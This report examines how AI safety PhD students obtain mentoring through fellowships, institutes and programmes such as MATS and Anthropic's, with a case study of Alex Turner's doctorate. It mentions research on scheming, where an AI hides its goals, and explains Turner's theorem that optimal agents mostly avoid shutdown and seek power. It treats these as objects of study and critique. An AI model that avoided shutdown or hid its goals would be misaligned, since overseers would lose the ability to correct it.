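In 2024 a group of researchers argued online about whether professors would mean it when they promised FLI to support a Buterin fellow's work.

MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers with the help of mentors, published a report on hiring called *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety* (2024). For the report, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders. The funders of independent researchers would have preferred more proposals in a few established directions to many speculative new ones. In the comments on the report, a critic named Tsvi argued for nearly the reverse, that funders should give promising newcomers about three years to think about the core problems of alignment, with no fixed plan and little evaluation. Ryan Kidd,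 one of the report's co-authors, replied that this sounded a lot like an exploratory PhD. Kidd could recommend grants through Manifund, a funding platform, and offered to consider them for students who wanted to do such a PhD.

Tsvi thought FLI's requirement was reasonable, and even necessary, but expected professors to say whatever would bring in a funded student. He was at least slightly familiar with about a dozen of the academics on FLI's public list of those interested in existential safety, and guessed that roughly 1.5 of them would happily support a PhD student who was really exploring. David Krueger accounted for 0.7 of the 1.5. Another commenter, who largely shared Tsvi's view, would have recommended three or four people on the list if they agreed at the outset to exploratory aims and to very few or no required publications.

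Kidd's argument relied on the essay by Gleave and colleagues, which Gleave published that March. According to the essay, universities judge advisors by how well their students do, so an advisor wants the student to publish respected work as first author, get a top research job and become known. Funding is more or less certain for three to five years, which leaves time to try two or more risky ideas, and a student with a hands-off advisor can work on almost anything. Kidd added that a fellowship guaranteed in advance, such as FLI's, made it less likely that somebody would steer the research too much.

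Tsvi more or less admitted that the figure was a guess about people Tsvi hardly knew, and gave no example of a professor who had broken a promise. The figure also applies only to unusually open-ended research. A student who wants to test whether a language model resists deliberate attacks can write a plan, run experiments and submit a paper within a year, and a machine learning professor has no particular reason to object. We can infer very little from the figure about how many professors would let that student down.

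The worry about incentives is stronger than the number, and it applies even if everyone is honest. A professor can sincerely support research on existential safety and still expect regular conference papers, because that is how they help all their students. A student who wants to spend two years on a vague but possibly important question would feel that help as pressure to drop the question.

Gleave and colleagues describe the same incentive as Tsvi, but they have different students in mind and count it as an advantage. It is an advantage for a student with a publishable topic, because the advisor gains as much from good papers on safety as from good papers on anything else. But Gleave and colleagues also concede that academic rewards have little to do with real-world impact, and that many students waste their freedom on low-risk, incremental projects.

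Gleave's own PhD is also weak evidence, because his advisor worked in the field. He remembered an advisor who wanted high-quality research and not just publications, and he had almost complete control over his time. But his advisor was Stuart Russell, and Gleave belonged to CHAI and had outside funding from an Open Philanthropy fellowship, according to Foresight Institute's *Adam Gleave*. A student with the same fellowship but an uninterested professor could not count on the same experience.

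A student with guaranteed funding doesn't depend on the advisor's grants but still needs the advisor's approval. At MIT the supervisor must agree that the proposal is adequate, and at Berkeley the advisor decides when the thesis is ready. A student can change advisors, as Alex Turner did during his PhD at Oregon State University, and Berkeley's handbook describes this as fairly common, if awkward. A Buterin fellow who changed advisors also needed the new advisor's promise.

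The second commenter's conditions would have made the promise more useful. If a professor agrees in advance that two papers will be enough, or that the student need not produce any in the first year, the student can hold them to that.

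## How researchers at nonprofits and labs guided the students

A student whose professor has agreed to such terms still needs someone who can judge whether the research question is worth asking. Some students found that person at a research institute that gave them a desk. Others found a mentor through an internship, a mentoring programme or, from 2025, a fellowship at an AI lab. A place at an institute could last for the whole degree, but most of the other arrangements ended within six months unless extended.

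### A desk at the Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which closed in 2024, was an Oxford institute where philosophers, mathematicians and scientists studied humanity's long-term prospects, including the risks from AI. In 2018 it announced up to eight scholarships for students starting a DPhil (Oxford's PhD) the following academic year. According to the University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme*, they would get full funding, office space in the institute and a chance to join its activities. Good Ventures recorded that Open Philanthropy gave FHI $939,263 for new DPhil positions.

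Students had to apply first to an ordinary Oxford department by its January deadline. Once the department had made its offers, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) invited the candidates it recommended to fill in a separate application. FHI's *Open Positions at FHI* gives the same order.

A scholar's supervisor did not need to be attached to FHI, according to a scholarship blog's copy of the call, *Future of Humanity Institute DPhil Scholarships for Home/EU or Overseas Students* (2018). FHI's own page is consistent with this, since it lists only a place on an Oxford DPhil and an interest in the institute's subjects as requirements. The call covered 70 degree programmes, from neuroscience to law, and FHI's own staff could hardly have supervised them all.

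The scholarship paid fees and at least £19,000 a year for living costs, £4,000 more than the stipend Mindermann had asked the Long-Term Future Fund to top up. It lasted as long as the course, provided the student made satisfactory academic progress. Students chose their own problem within wide limits, though FHI had a weak preference for areas it already worked on, including AI safety and AI strategy. FHI also offered mentoring from its researchers, including Owen Cotton-Barratt, who coordinated the scholarships, but did not specify in the call how often they would meet students.

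Scholars could also take part in the Future of Humanity Institute's (FHI's) *Research Scholars Programme*, a two-year training scheme for salaried researchers. Full members met a personal advisor every fortnight, could do six-week projects under a supervisor, and reviewed their work every quarter with an advisory board. FHI let people combine membership with a degree only in unusual circumstances, so most DPhil scholars probably got the seminars and working groups without the fortnightly advisor.

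The students did have access to FHI's office, which it shared with the Global Priorities Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism. FHI served lunch there every day, so a student could try out an idea on a researcher over the meal without arranging a call. This is very useful to someone whose own department has nobody to ask.

Some students were affiliated with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) without receiving the scholarship. Ondrej Bajgar left the training scheme for a DPhil in Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems at Oxford. A British public funder and DeepMind funded his doctorate, and FHI appointed him a "DPhil affiliate", according to its *Next steps for departing research scholars*.

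In November 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $9,798 to Mrinank Sharma, a first-year student in the same doctoral programme and an FHI affiliate. A team at Imperial College London had invited him to help estimate the effects of lifting and then reimposing COVID-19 restrictions, and the grant covered his living costs during a break from his studies. Bergal, who wrote up the grant, doubted that the research would matter much for the long-term future. She supported the grant because Sharma ran Oxford's AI safety group, seemed committed to the field, and could build a reputation in machine learning unusually quickly through work on the pandemic.

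A leading machine learning conference had already picked one of Sharma's COVID papers for a spotlight talk. Another, which compared restrictions in 41 countries, appeared in *Science*, and FHI listed it among the achievements of its research scholars. Sharma's 18 co-authors on the *Science* paper included Mindermann and Mindermann's supervisor, Yarin Gal.

The grant report does not name Sharma's supervisor or anyone at FHI who guided him, so his case is better evidence about the influence of the people around a student than about mentoring. Within about a year of starting, he was publishing with people connected to FHI on a subject unrelated to AI safety. A funder that cared about safety then paid for more of that work. An outside mentor with a twelve-week project to finish would have had little reason to encourage work on an unrelated subject.

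### Internships and visits

Students at other universities had to go to the mentors. CHAI and the safety teams at some AI labs took interns. An intern usually joins a project that the host already wants done, works on it full-time for a few months, and leaves. The host picks and pays the intern, and has a good reason to supervise closely, because a project that stalls in the second month of three will not be finished.

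Stephen Casper worked with CHAI before starting his PhD at MIT, according to the biographies in *2024 Mentors* from the ERA Fellowship, which pairs newcomers to the field with more experienced researchers. Such early work can teach someone what the field considers a good question and lead to a reference from a knowledgeable person, but it comes too early to help with a thesis.

Tomek Korbak found several outside mentors in succession while writing his thesis at the University of Sussex on aligning language models with human preferences. They worked on the same subject. As a visiting researcher at New York University and FAR AI, a safety nonprofit, he worked with Ethan Perez, Sam Bowman and Kyunghyun Cho. Perez had been an Open Philanthropy fellow a few years earlier. By his final year, Korbak had also worked with Owain Evans, of Oxford, on testing language models for dangerous capabilities.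 Korbak's biography has no mention of his advisor at Sussex, who may have been closely involved.

FHI took visitors as well. Its alignment fellowship lasted three months or more, and its summer fellowship six to eight weeks. Academic visitors could stay from a few days to a year, but first had to propose a project to an FHI researcher who would be excited to host them. FHI could sometimes arrange funding. This arrangement mainly suited students who already knew whom to write to.

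### Mentoring programmes

MATS let people apply for a mentor without already knowing one. According to MATS (2026), it supported more than 500 researchers with over 100 mentors between late 2021 and January 2026. Mentors were much scarcer when Critch was writing.

The matching resembles PhD admission, as MATS's *Frequently asked questions* also says. Applicants first choose broad research areas. Those who pass the early tests apply to particular "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a research agenda. Mentors read the applications, often hold interviews or set a work test, and rank the people they want. Applicants rank the streams, and MATS uses both rankings to decide who gets an offer. A mentor who has chosen a student this way has at least read about their work and wants to supervise it, which an advisor's signature on a form doesn't guarantee.

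Mentors differ widely in how much of the research problem they choose. In MATS's autumn 2026 programme, two mentors who study scheming, in which an AI system hides its real goals, set the overall direction. An epidemiologist let the fellow choose from a short list of projects. Another biosecurity mentor let the fellow choose the project, subject to approval. This mentor planned to meet for half an hour every Monday and Thursday but would not debug code. In the stream run by Anthropic staff, mentors pitched projects at the start, fellows had about a week to try some out, and whoever had pitched a project became its primary mentor.

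A PhD student whose advisor cannot judge safety questions might do best with a mentor who suggests one to work on, though the mentor's question may not fit the thesis. A student who proposes the project can make it fit, but must already know which questions are worth studying.

MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. At the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that does theoretical work, two or three hours a week is not unusual. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, whom MATS employs to follow the project and help when it gets stuck. The research manager therefore takes on one of the advisor's eight jobs, watching progress, for the length of the programme.

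MATS pays $1,600 a week and provides housing, travel, office space and weekday meals for the twelve-week programme that starts in January 2027. Any adult may apply, so enrolled PhD students are eligible, but the programme normally takes 40 hours a week. MATS will reduce this to 20 for exceptionally strong candidates with other serious commitments. Students who need a visa to come to the United States can take the part-time version only in Britain or remotely.

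PhD students were a minority of the 63 participants in the winter 2023–24 MATS programme. MATS reported that 48% were studying for a bachelor's, master's or doctoral degree, and another 10% already had a PhD. The programme has grown a lot since then, and the mix may have changed.

In a MATS survey of alumni, 72% considered mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their fellow participants. The respondents were judging a programme that had paid them, but the result is consistent with what Hammond and Casper said about the other people in a research group. A student who is the only person in a department working on safety gets temporary labmates as well as a mentor.

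The mentors whom alumni found less valuable generally had very little time or little mentoring experience. This is a concern for programmes that recruit PhD students as mentors. ERA's mentors in 2023 and 2024 included Casper, Lauro Langosco and Usman Anwar, who were all still working on their own doctorates. They knew the field and may well have had more time to give than a senior researcher at a lab, but they had less practice in judging whether somebody else's idea was promising.

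At the end of the main programme, fellows present their work and can apply to continue for another six or twelve months. They need their mentor's endorsement, and reviewers judge their work without knowing whose it is. MATS now arranges the funding, which fellows once had to raise themselves, according to an older edition of its *Frequently Asked Questions*. MATS advertised a stipend of $7,680 a month, plus money for computing, for the extension after the autumn 2026 programme.

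MATS's current figures show that about 80% of fellows who apply for an extension get one. In January 2026 it reported that roughly 75% of all fellows continued, and that extensions accounted for about 60% of the time people spent in the programme. For a PhD student, the extension is the part of the programme that starts to resemble supervision, although MATS expects fellows to work very independently by then. It also means spending up to another year either splitting time between MATS and the university or on leave from the university.

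### Fellowships at AI labs

Anthropic began a similar programme in 2025, planning to take 10 to 15 people for six months of full-time safety research from that March. It has since shortened the fellowship to four months and taken more than 200 fellows. Mentors pitch ideas that match the company's research priorities, and each fellow chooses one and develops it with the mentor. According to Anthropic, over 65% of fellows have published work from the fellowship and over 35% have joined the company full-time.

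Anthropic pays its fellows far more than a doctoral stipend. It offered fellows in the United States $3,850 a week for the groups starting in May and July 2026, so a fellow would earn more in eleven weeks than a Buterin fellow received for a year's living costs. Anthropic also provides about $15,000 a month for computing, which few university advisors could spend on one student's experiments.

Enrolled PhD students may join the Anthropic Fellows Program if they can work on it full-time. In 2025 Anthropic was open to people with other obligations, such as coursework, as long as they could give their research project 40 hours a week. In its 2026 posting, Anthropic asks for four months of full-time availability and does not exclude students. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* appears in a listing for graduate students, while USC Viterbi's *Apply Today* (2026) recommends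 the programme to recent graduates and people about to graduate.

Work permission may be a bigger obstacle than enrolment. Anthropic's fellows need the right to work full-time in the United States, Britain or Canada, and the company does not sponsor their visas. Foreign PhD students often have visas that restrict outside work, so they would need permission first. MATS can support a visa for people coming to the United States, which makes it the easier choice for a student enrolled in Germany, for example.

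OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship in April as a pilot that would run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows get an OpenAI mentor, a monthly stipend and computing support. They can work remotely or in Berkeley at Constellation, a shared workspace for safety researchers. By the end, they have to produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset. They have no access to OpenAI's internal systems, so a student could not use the fellowship to study an unreleased model.

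OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether enrolled PhD students are eligible. It prioritizes research ability over credentials and leaves the detailed eligibility rules to the application form. The dates would still be difficult for many students. OpenAI promised decisions by 25 July, about seven weeks before the start, and the fellowship takes up the whole autumn term. A computer science student at MIT would need leave or an exception to the department's rule on internships. Constellation hosts its own funded program, which lasts three to six months (USC Viterbi, 2025), and a stay much longer than three months would raise the same difficulty.

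A fellowship at a lab can also lead a student to leave the PhD. Anthropic looks for fellows who would be interested in working there full-time, and a job offer may be the best result for the student. Ngo's year at Cambridge ended in much the same way. But a fellowship may not suit a student who mainly wants help with a thesis, because the lab chooses projects to suit its own research, as Guo's advisor did with Klee, and the mentor has no particular stake in the thesis.

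### Twelve hours in a five-year PhD

A hypothetical student who works 40 hours a week, 48 weeks a year, would spend 9,600 hours on a five-year PhD. If the student had a one-hour call with an outside mentor every week of a twelve-week programme, the calls would total 12 hours.

| Illustration | Hours of conversation |
|---|---|
| One hour a week for 12 weeks | 12 |
| The same, continued through a 12-month extension | 60 |
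| One hour every other week for the whole PhD | 120 |
| One hour a week for the whole PhD | 240 |

Twelve hours of mentoring is one hour for every 800 the student works, and a tenth of what they would get over the whole degree at the fortnightly rate Gleave and colleagues recommended. Even a year's extension at the full weekly rate would bring the total to only half the recommended amount.

Counting calls leaves out messages, comments on drafts and chance conversations in a shared office, which in some programmes may take up more of the mentor's time than calls. Some hours also help much more than others, since a mentor who spends one hour talking a student out of six months of fruitless work saves the student nearly a thousand hours. The best time for a short programme may therefore be just before the student commits to a thesis topic, when there are still several ideas to rule out.

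A student who meets a mentor for twelve weeks in the second year will still need guidance when they have new results to interpret in the third and a different set of ideas in the fourth. An advisor who couldn't judge the student's first question probably can't judge the ones that grew out of it.

### Why some mentors stayed

A shared office makes it easy to keep talking. Researchers at FHI could talk to a student down the hall without renewing a programme or finding a free hour, and a researcher who had heard about a project for two years already knew the background to the latest problem. But the student had to live in the same city as the office, which ruled this out for people like Moreno.

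Unfinished joint work is another reason to stay in touch. In the Anthropic stream at MATS, fellows often receive more funding and mentoring after the programme so that they can complete their project, usually as first or joint first author of a paper. The mentor wants the paper too, so the two can keep working together well past the twelfth week, but only until they finish, unless they start another project.

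Some students took a second position during their PhD. Alan Chan was a final-year PhD student at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and also a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to his ERA biography. Robert Kirk was a fourth-year PhD student at University College London while working as a research scientist at the British government's AI safety institute. An employer has its own reasons to make sure research gets done and to give staff someone to talk to, but it may also want them to spend their most productive hours on work other than the thesis.

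The most dependable arrangement is for the university to appoint the mentor as a co-supervisor. Oxford does this regularly in a doctoral programme on the foundations of AI that has no special connection with safety. University of Oxford's *Application Guidance* requires the main supervisor to come from the programme's own pool and encourages students to have a co-supervisor from the research team at EIT, the outside institute the programme is named after. An academic who answers to the university and an outside researcher then supervise the thesis together.

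Mindermann had hoped for a desk and a co-supervisor at FHI. At three joint meetings a month, he would have had twelve in four months, as many as a MATS fellow has in twelve weeks of weekly calls, and his professor would have attended them.

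## Feedback when the two guides know different things

A student with a university advisor and an outside mentor needs feedback on whether the work is correct, whether the problem is worth solving, and whether the thesis is making progress.

An advisor from another field can usually give feedback on correctness if the thesis borrows its methods from that field. This feedback covers proofs, code, statistics, and whether the results support the paper's claims.

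Feedback on whether the problem is worth solving is harder to get, partly because "worth" has two meanings. A machine learning professor knows what conference reviewers will find new and interesting, but judging whether an answer would reduce the risk from advanced AI requires some idea of how such systems might go wrong and what other people have already tried. Even outside mentors who work on AI safety often disagree about this.

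Feedback on progress, such as pointing out that a chapter due in March has not appeared by June, requires no special knowledge of the topic, but it requires regular contact and remembering what the student planned. The advisor is in the best position to give it, since most outside mentors see only one project for a few months. If the advisor is nominal, the student may not get this feedback from anyone. Guo got none during his ten weeks alone at Stanford.

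The feedback a student is most likely to miss requires judging both a problem's worth and the student's progress on it, such as advice to drop a problem after two years of good work. The advisor sees papers coming out and isn't worried, while the mentor comments only on the draft they receive. Alex Turner, who did a PhD at Oregon State University from 2016 to 2022, had a great deal of outside feedback and still decided at the end that he had stayed on his problems too long. His case is unusually easy to follow because he wrote about it at both the start and the end of his PhD.

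### Turner changes advisor

In early 2018 Turner was a second-year student with a paid research post in computational chemistry. He had recently become convinced that advanced AI could be dangerous but had read no research results on the subject. CHAI was advertising a summer internship that called for a strong mathematical background and a research proposal. In *Swimming Upstream*, his 2018 account of what followed, Turner says he opened the list of safety problems that Steinhardt had co-written, picked the one that interested him most and had an idea within about twenty minutes. He assumed the idea was either old or wrong, tried to find flaws in it, ran experiments, and made it his proposal.

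During a taxi ride, Anna Salamon of the nonprofit Center for Applied Rationality asked Turner why, then, he was working on molecules. He put off thinking about it for a week. He admired his advisor, whom he does not name, but they disagreed about how important it was to prepare safety measures for more advanced AI, and Turner suspected that the advisor would not support a change of topic. Leaving the lab meant giving up a paid post, with no promise of funding after the summer. If no other professor would take him, he might have to abandon the degree or borrow tens of thousands of dollars.

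He consulted his university's confidential advice service, friends, and safety researchers at several organisations, including MIRI and FLI. He also imagined looking back a year later on the switch as a terrible mistake, and asked himself why it had gone wrong. CHAI accepted him. He found a new advisor and arranged to spend the summer working under both that advisor and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of CHAI.

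Turner recalled in *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022) that he would "rather get expelled than not do" the internship. He mentions no threat of expulsion, and the dangers he listed in 2018 were running out of money and failing to find a professor. The remark is good evidence of his determination, but not of what the university would have done.

Prasad Tadepalli, a specialist in planning and reinforcement learning, advised Turner for the rest of his degree. In the acknowledgements of his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner thanks Tadepalli for "patient, knowledgeable advice" and for trusting him to follow his own directions before they obviously made sense. Tadepalli also worked with him on papers. He was an engaged advisor from a neighbouring field, so Turner's case is weak evidence of what happens to students whose advisors only sign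 forms.

### A grant that did not endorse the topic

Turner's first topic was impact measures, which penalise an AI system for disturbing the world more than its task requires. For example, a robot crossing a room might kick a credit card under the fridge because nobody thought to penalise that. Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, rewards the system for its main task and penalises it for changing its own ability to do a range of other tasks, which the designers can pick at random. The hope is that a system that could still do many other things has also left intact whatever its designers really wanted.

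The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) grant report lists $30,000 for this work. Turner, by then a third-year student supporting himself through a teaching assistantship, asked for one or more terms of funding so that he could do research instead. He planned to write publishable material for his thesis and to study two problems on MIRI's agenda: how to build an AI that lets people correct it, and how to build one that doesn't pursue its goal to extremes.

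Oliver Habryka, who later that year wrote up Mindermann's grant, admired how Turner worked. Turner had read many mathematics textbooks and reviewed them publicly on LessWrong. He had asked early on what he should study, started proposing solutions long before he finished studying, and written up his ideas clearly enough for others to criticise.

Habryka thought much less of the topic, impact measures, which he considered "very unlikely" to produce much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment. Some other researchers had told him the same. He asked readers to treat the grant as an endorsement of Turner's process, not his research direction. Others, whose judgment he trusted, were excited about the work, and without them he would probably have recommended a smaller grant or none.

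Students rarely get such a frank opinion from a funder. Turner got this one with three years left to act on it, and the funder also provided the money to continue.

Turner quoted the criticism in a public question, *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, and gave himself five minutes to list reasons why Habryka might be right. He wrote that a solution probably wouldn't help anyone give an AI the right values, and that companies might skip a safety measure that made their systems slower or more expensive. Even if most developers used it, he added, the first one to set the penalty too low could ruin everything.

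Several people answered the question in detail on LessWrong, where it was titled *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. Wei Dai expected the method to work in toy models but fail in the real world, where the definition of a harmful side effect is too complex to capture. Another respondent quoted Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, who thought it hard to design a measure that didn't depend on human values, prevented every catastrophe and still let the AI do anything useful. A third warned that a measure might track the positions of air molecules, and suggested trying the method in bigger simulated worlds, such as Atari games, to see whether the objections were fatal.

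Turner later tried something similar. In one chapter of his dissertation, he tested the method in environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by simple rules, and found that it still worked without hurting performance on the main task. This was useful evidence on whether the method could handle a more complicated world, but it didn't resolve Turner's own doubt about whether a working method would help with alignment.

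### What a planning specialist can check in a theorem

Turner's other main topic was whether AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studied this using the Markov decision process, a standard model in planning. The model consists of a set of states, the actions that move an agent between them, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible. Tadepalli, a specialist in planning, and Shah, a safety researcher, were both co-authors.

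One of its results is about an agent that cares only about its average reward over an endless future. Suppose such an agent can settle permanently in one of three states: switched off, in the kitchen or in the garden. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3, one to each state.

| Off | Kitchen | Garden | Where the agent settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Off |
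| 2 | 3 | 1 | Kitchen |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Kitchen |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Garden |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Garden |

The agent accepts shutdown in two cases and avoids it in four. With a hundred places to settle and a hundred different rewards, it would accept shutdown in only one case in a hundred.

The general theorem covers any set of rewards and counts the ways of shuffling them among the states. For any state where the agent could stay for good, if there is at least one other such state, at least as many shuffles make it best to settle elsewhere as make it best to settle there. The proof pairs each shuffle that makes "off" the best place to be with a different one that makes "kitchen" best, by swapping the rewards of those two states. The shuffles that favour shutdown therefore can't outnumber those that favour settling elsewhere.

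Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man. In their example, if the player goes left, a ghost kills them and the game stays over forever. Going any other way keeps thousands of long-run outcomes possible. For most possible rewards, including ones very different from the game's usual score, the best policy does not go left.

A planning specialist can check all of this, including the pairing argument and whether shutdown really is a state with no exit. They might also point out that the theorem concerns where an agent settles, so a robot may still pause in a state where it would not stay. They could object that real systems rarely see the full state of their surroundings and that trained policies are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues concede both points and say they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

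In late 2019 Turner published *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* because Shah and another alignment researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, had found that he misinterpreted an earlier version of the theory, although the proof was correct. Shah suggested an example to show the problem. A person can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third and still allows college afterwards. Turner defined power roughly as how well an agent can do on average across many possible goals. If the value of each career is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of three careers averages 3/4 and the best of two averages 2/3, so trade school gives more power. But two times out of three the best career requires college, and the person should go straight there.

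So an agent won't necessarily head for the state with the most power. Turner knew of no error in his proofs, but he softened his description of them, and the later paper includes a counterexample with the same numbers. Two people who knew why the claim mattered had caught a correctness problem that checking the proofs alone would have missed. A planning specialist could have caught it too, since the example needs only simple arithmetic. Turner doesn't say whether Tadepalli read the original post before it went online.

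### What takes knowledge of AI safety

Whether the theorem should worry anyone depends on how it relates to the systems people will build. The count gives every shuffle of the rewards equal weight, but engineers do not choose rewards at random. The philosopher David Thorstad makes this one of his main objections in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He wants to know what will happen given the choices human designers actually make. Choosing well may be difficult, but he thinks that claim needs a separate argument.

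Thorstad also thinks the theorem is about the wrong kind of behaviour. Avoiding shutdown and keeping options open are very different from seizing so much power that humanity permanently loses control. He writes that money helps with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. We can infer little about agents with several concerns from a theorem about agents that maximise a single reward.

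Turner and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but reply that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage dangerous power-seeking. That is plausible, but it is a judgment about engineering and future AI that the proof does not establish. By October 2024, Turner was still proud of the mathematics, but he sometimes imagined retracting the paper in case it misled people into treating optimal policies as a practical guide to how trained systems behave.

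An advisor in planning could reasonably have approved the paper without considering these questions. A mentor in AI safety would have been more likely to raise them, but could not have settled them. Safety researchers helped write the paper, and others recommended it to colleagues.

### What Turner came to regret

Turner wrote his retrospective as he finished the degree. It covers only the last four years, because including the first two would have made the section on mistakes "far too long".

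Several of the mistakes involved other people's opinions. When a respected researcher's comment confused him, he assumed he had misread it and moved on. He studied subjects such as topology partly because he felt indebted to thinkers who knew more than he did. He worried about upvotes, and about somebody tearing down a post with a gap in it. At the start he had thought it sensible to earn respect first, since other people's feedback was a better guide than his own taste, but he kept relying on their feedback long after his taste had improved.

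Much of Turner's outside feedback came through LessWrong, where he was also building a reputation. A student who posts a half-formed idea there may get better criticism than an advisor would give, but risks looking silly to people whose good opinion could matter for the next grant or job. Raising the idea with an advisor in a private meeting doesn't carry that risk. Turner doesn't make this comparison himself, but it fits what he says about his anxiety.

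He also thought he had chosen problems because they were comfortable, as he enjoyed proving new theorems on questions with clear boundaries. He wished he had stopped working on both impact measures and power-seeking "way earlier". By 2022 he considered attainable utility preservation pointless for aligning artificial general intelligence, though he still liked it as research.

Turner had received advice that might have helped. At Berkeley in the summer of 2019, Daniel Filan suggested that he put together a picture of the whole alignment problem. Turner felt uncomfortable because he didn't know which problems would go where. He told himself it made more sense to read more papers first and let his views develop, but he later called this "a rationalization, plain and simple".

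Most of these realisations came in the spring of 2022, soon after a fellow researcher, Quintin Pope, approached Turner with a new theory based on how people form their values. Turner gave it about a 5% chance of being a fairly short path to solving alignment. He decided to publicise it anyway, although he expected to look a little silly.

### The reply that he was simply learning

One reader of the retrospective, who had also done a PhD, thought Turner was too hard on himself because most of the social mistakes were normal ways to learn. The reader argued that a new student who is confused by an expert's talk has usually misunderstood something, so it makes sense to defer. After several years the student knows more, and confusion is more often a sign that the expert is wrong. Catching up with productive researchers is a decent way to learn what a field knows, and wanting to impress the teacher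 works rather well for beginners. The reader therefore found it predictable that Turner noticed these habits near the end of his PhD, as he became an independent researcher. The reader also worried that newcomers would take the list of mistakes as advice to do the opposite from the first day.

Turner had already answered a similar objection from somebody else. His complaint was that he had learned mathematics to resemble people he admired, and that praise for it on LessWrong had made him care more about respect and less about solving the problem. He didn't think it had been wrong to learn mathematics.

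The reader is probably right about deference. Turner's later confidence would have hurt him in 2018, when he had just started reading about AI safety. But the reply focuses on the social mistakes and barely covers the years he spent on comfortable problems, the regret most relevant to supervision.

Another commenter, who had also given up on impact measures, asked why Turner wished he had left power-seeking sooner. Turner replied that he found it implausible that people would one day say alignment might not have been solved without his work on power-seeking. The commenter disagreed, thinking that others might use the theory to design systems without dangerous incentives. The commenter had also often sent researchers at DeepMind to the paper, because those researchers took a formal conference publication more seriously than older, informal arguments.

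### Whether closer supervision would have helped

Turner does not blame Tadepalli for any of this, and in the dissertation he thanks him for the freedom. One could still read the story as a case for an advisor who worked on AI safety and supervised more closely, but Turner's account can't establish that.

He did hear the relevant criticism in 2019, when Habryka doubted the topic in print and Filan told him to look at the whole problem. An advisor in the field might only have been one more person making it. The better argument for such an advisor is that they could have kept following up. Filan made a good suggestion one afternoon and had no particular reason to ask about it again, whereas an advisor could have asked to see the picture at the next meeting and the one after.

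An advisor in the field might equally have encouraged Turner to continue. The researchers who persuaded Habryka to make the grant liked impact measures, and Turner had collaborated on them with DeepMind's safety team. Any of those people would have been a natural choice of supervisor. His academic results were also encouraging, since NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, selected two of his papers for spotlight presentations. Close supervision by the advisor he left in 2018 might well have kept him working on molecules.

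Hindsight also makes Turner's retrospective harder to interpret. He wrote it while excited about a new theory, and he noticed that it had made him gloomier about older approaches without giving him any specific objection to them. In *2019 Review Rewrite*, posted in December 2020, he was still enthusiastic about the power-seeking work. He might have ranked his mistakes differently in another year. The PhD also did not end badly by ordinary standards, since Turner went on to a postdoctoral post at CHAI and later became a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

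The case gives some reason to doubt that a student with many outside readers has all the guidance they need. Turner and colleagues thank 29 people for feedback on the power-seeking paper, including Filan, Hadfield-Menell and Gleave. But reading a draft did not oblige any of them to ask Turner six months later why he was still working on the subject.

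## Who answers for the student when something goes wrong

A student with a nominal advisor and an outside mentor depends on the advisor, the mentor and a funder, who each have different duties and powers. The mentor often knows the research best but has no formal power over the degree or the money. In Turner's case, the university advisor had a duty to ask how he was getting on, and the funder could have refused him more money.

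| | Owes the student | Usually sees | Can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| University, through the advisor and department | A formal advisor, an examination and somewhere to take complaints | Forms and milestones, plus drafts if the advisor is engaged | Whether the student stays enrolled and passes |
| Funder | The promised money, on the published terms | The application, then brief reports | Whether payments continue |
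| Outside mentor | Whatever the mentor or the programme agreed to | The research itself, often for only a few months | Nothing formal, but the mentor can stop helping or refuse a reference |

The first row is based on the rules at Oxford, Berkeley and MIT, and other universities may have different rules. A mentor whom the university appoints as co-supervisor takes on some of the university's duties.

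### A stalled project

If a student's experiments stop working in August, a mentor who holds weekly calls will know by the end of the month, unless the mentoring programme finished in June. An advisor who sees the student every two weeks will also notice, even without following the details, and can alert the department. A nominal advisor may not find out until the next form is due. A Buterin fellow sends the Future of Life Institute (FLI) a one-page report each year by 1 July, so the funder may not hear about the problem for almost eleven months.

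A page is enough to confirm that the student is still eligible, but the student writes it, and a single page about a year's work may not show how well they spent the time. Guo could have filled a page with the papers he read during his ten weeks alone. Turner could have listed two spotlight papers on problems he later wished he had dropped sooner. A student who spent the year showing that four promising ideas didn't work might have used the time better than either of them and still have the least impressive page.

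FLI expects more from its postdoctoral fellows. Their three years of funding must be renewed annually, based on "satisfactory progress reports", according to My Research Connect's *Applications Open for 2026 Vitalik Buterin PhD and Postdoctoral Fellowships*. A postdoc has no thesis committee, so FLI has more reason to judge the work itself. With PhD students, it can reasonably leave that to the university. But if the advisor and the outside mentor each assume the other is checking the student's work, it may go unchecked.

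Funders have a good reason to require little reporting. A student who must report a result every quarter will choose problems that produce results that quickly, and a fellowship is supposed to free students from that pressure. Tsvi, the critic who wanted funders to support three years of open-ended thinking, went further and proposed that funders tell students in writing that journals, conferences and professors could not judge success on the core problems of alignment. Ryan Kidd of MATS doubted that no-questions-asked stipends would work for young researchers who lacked mentorship, useful feedback and other support.

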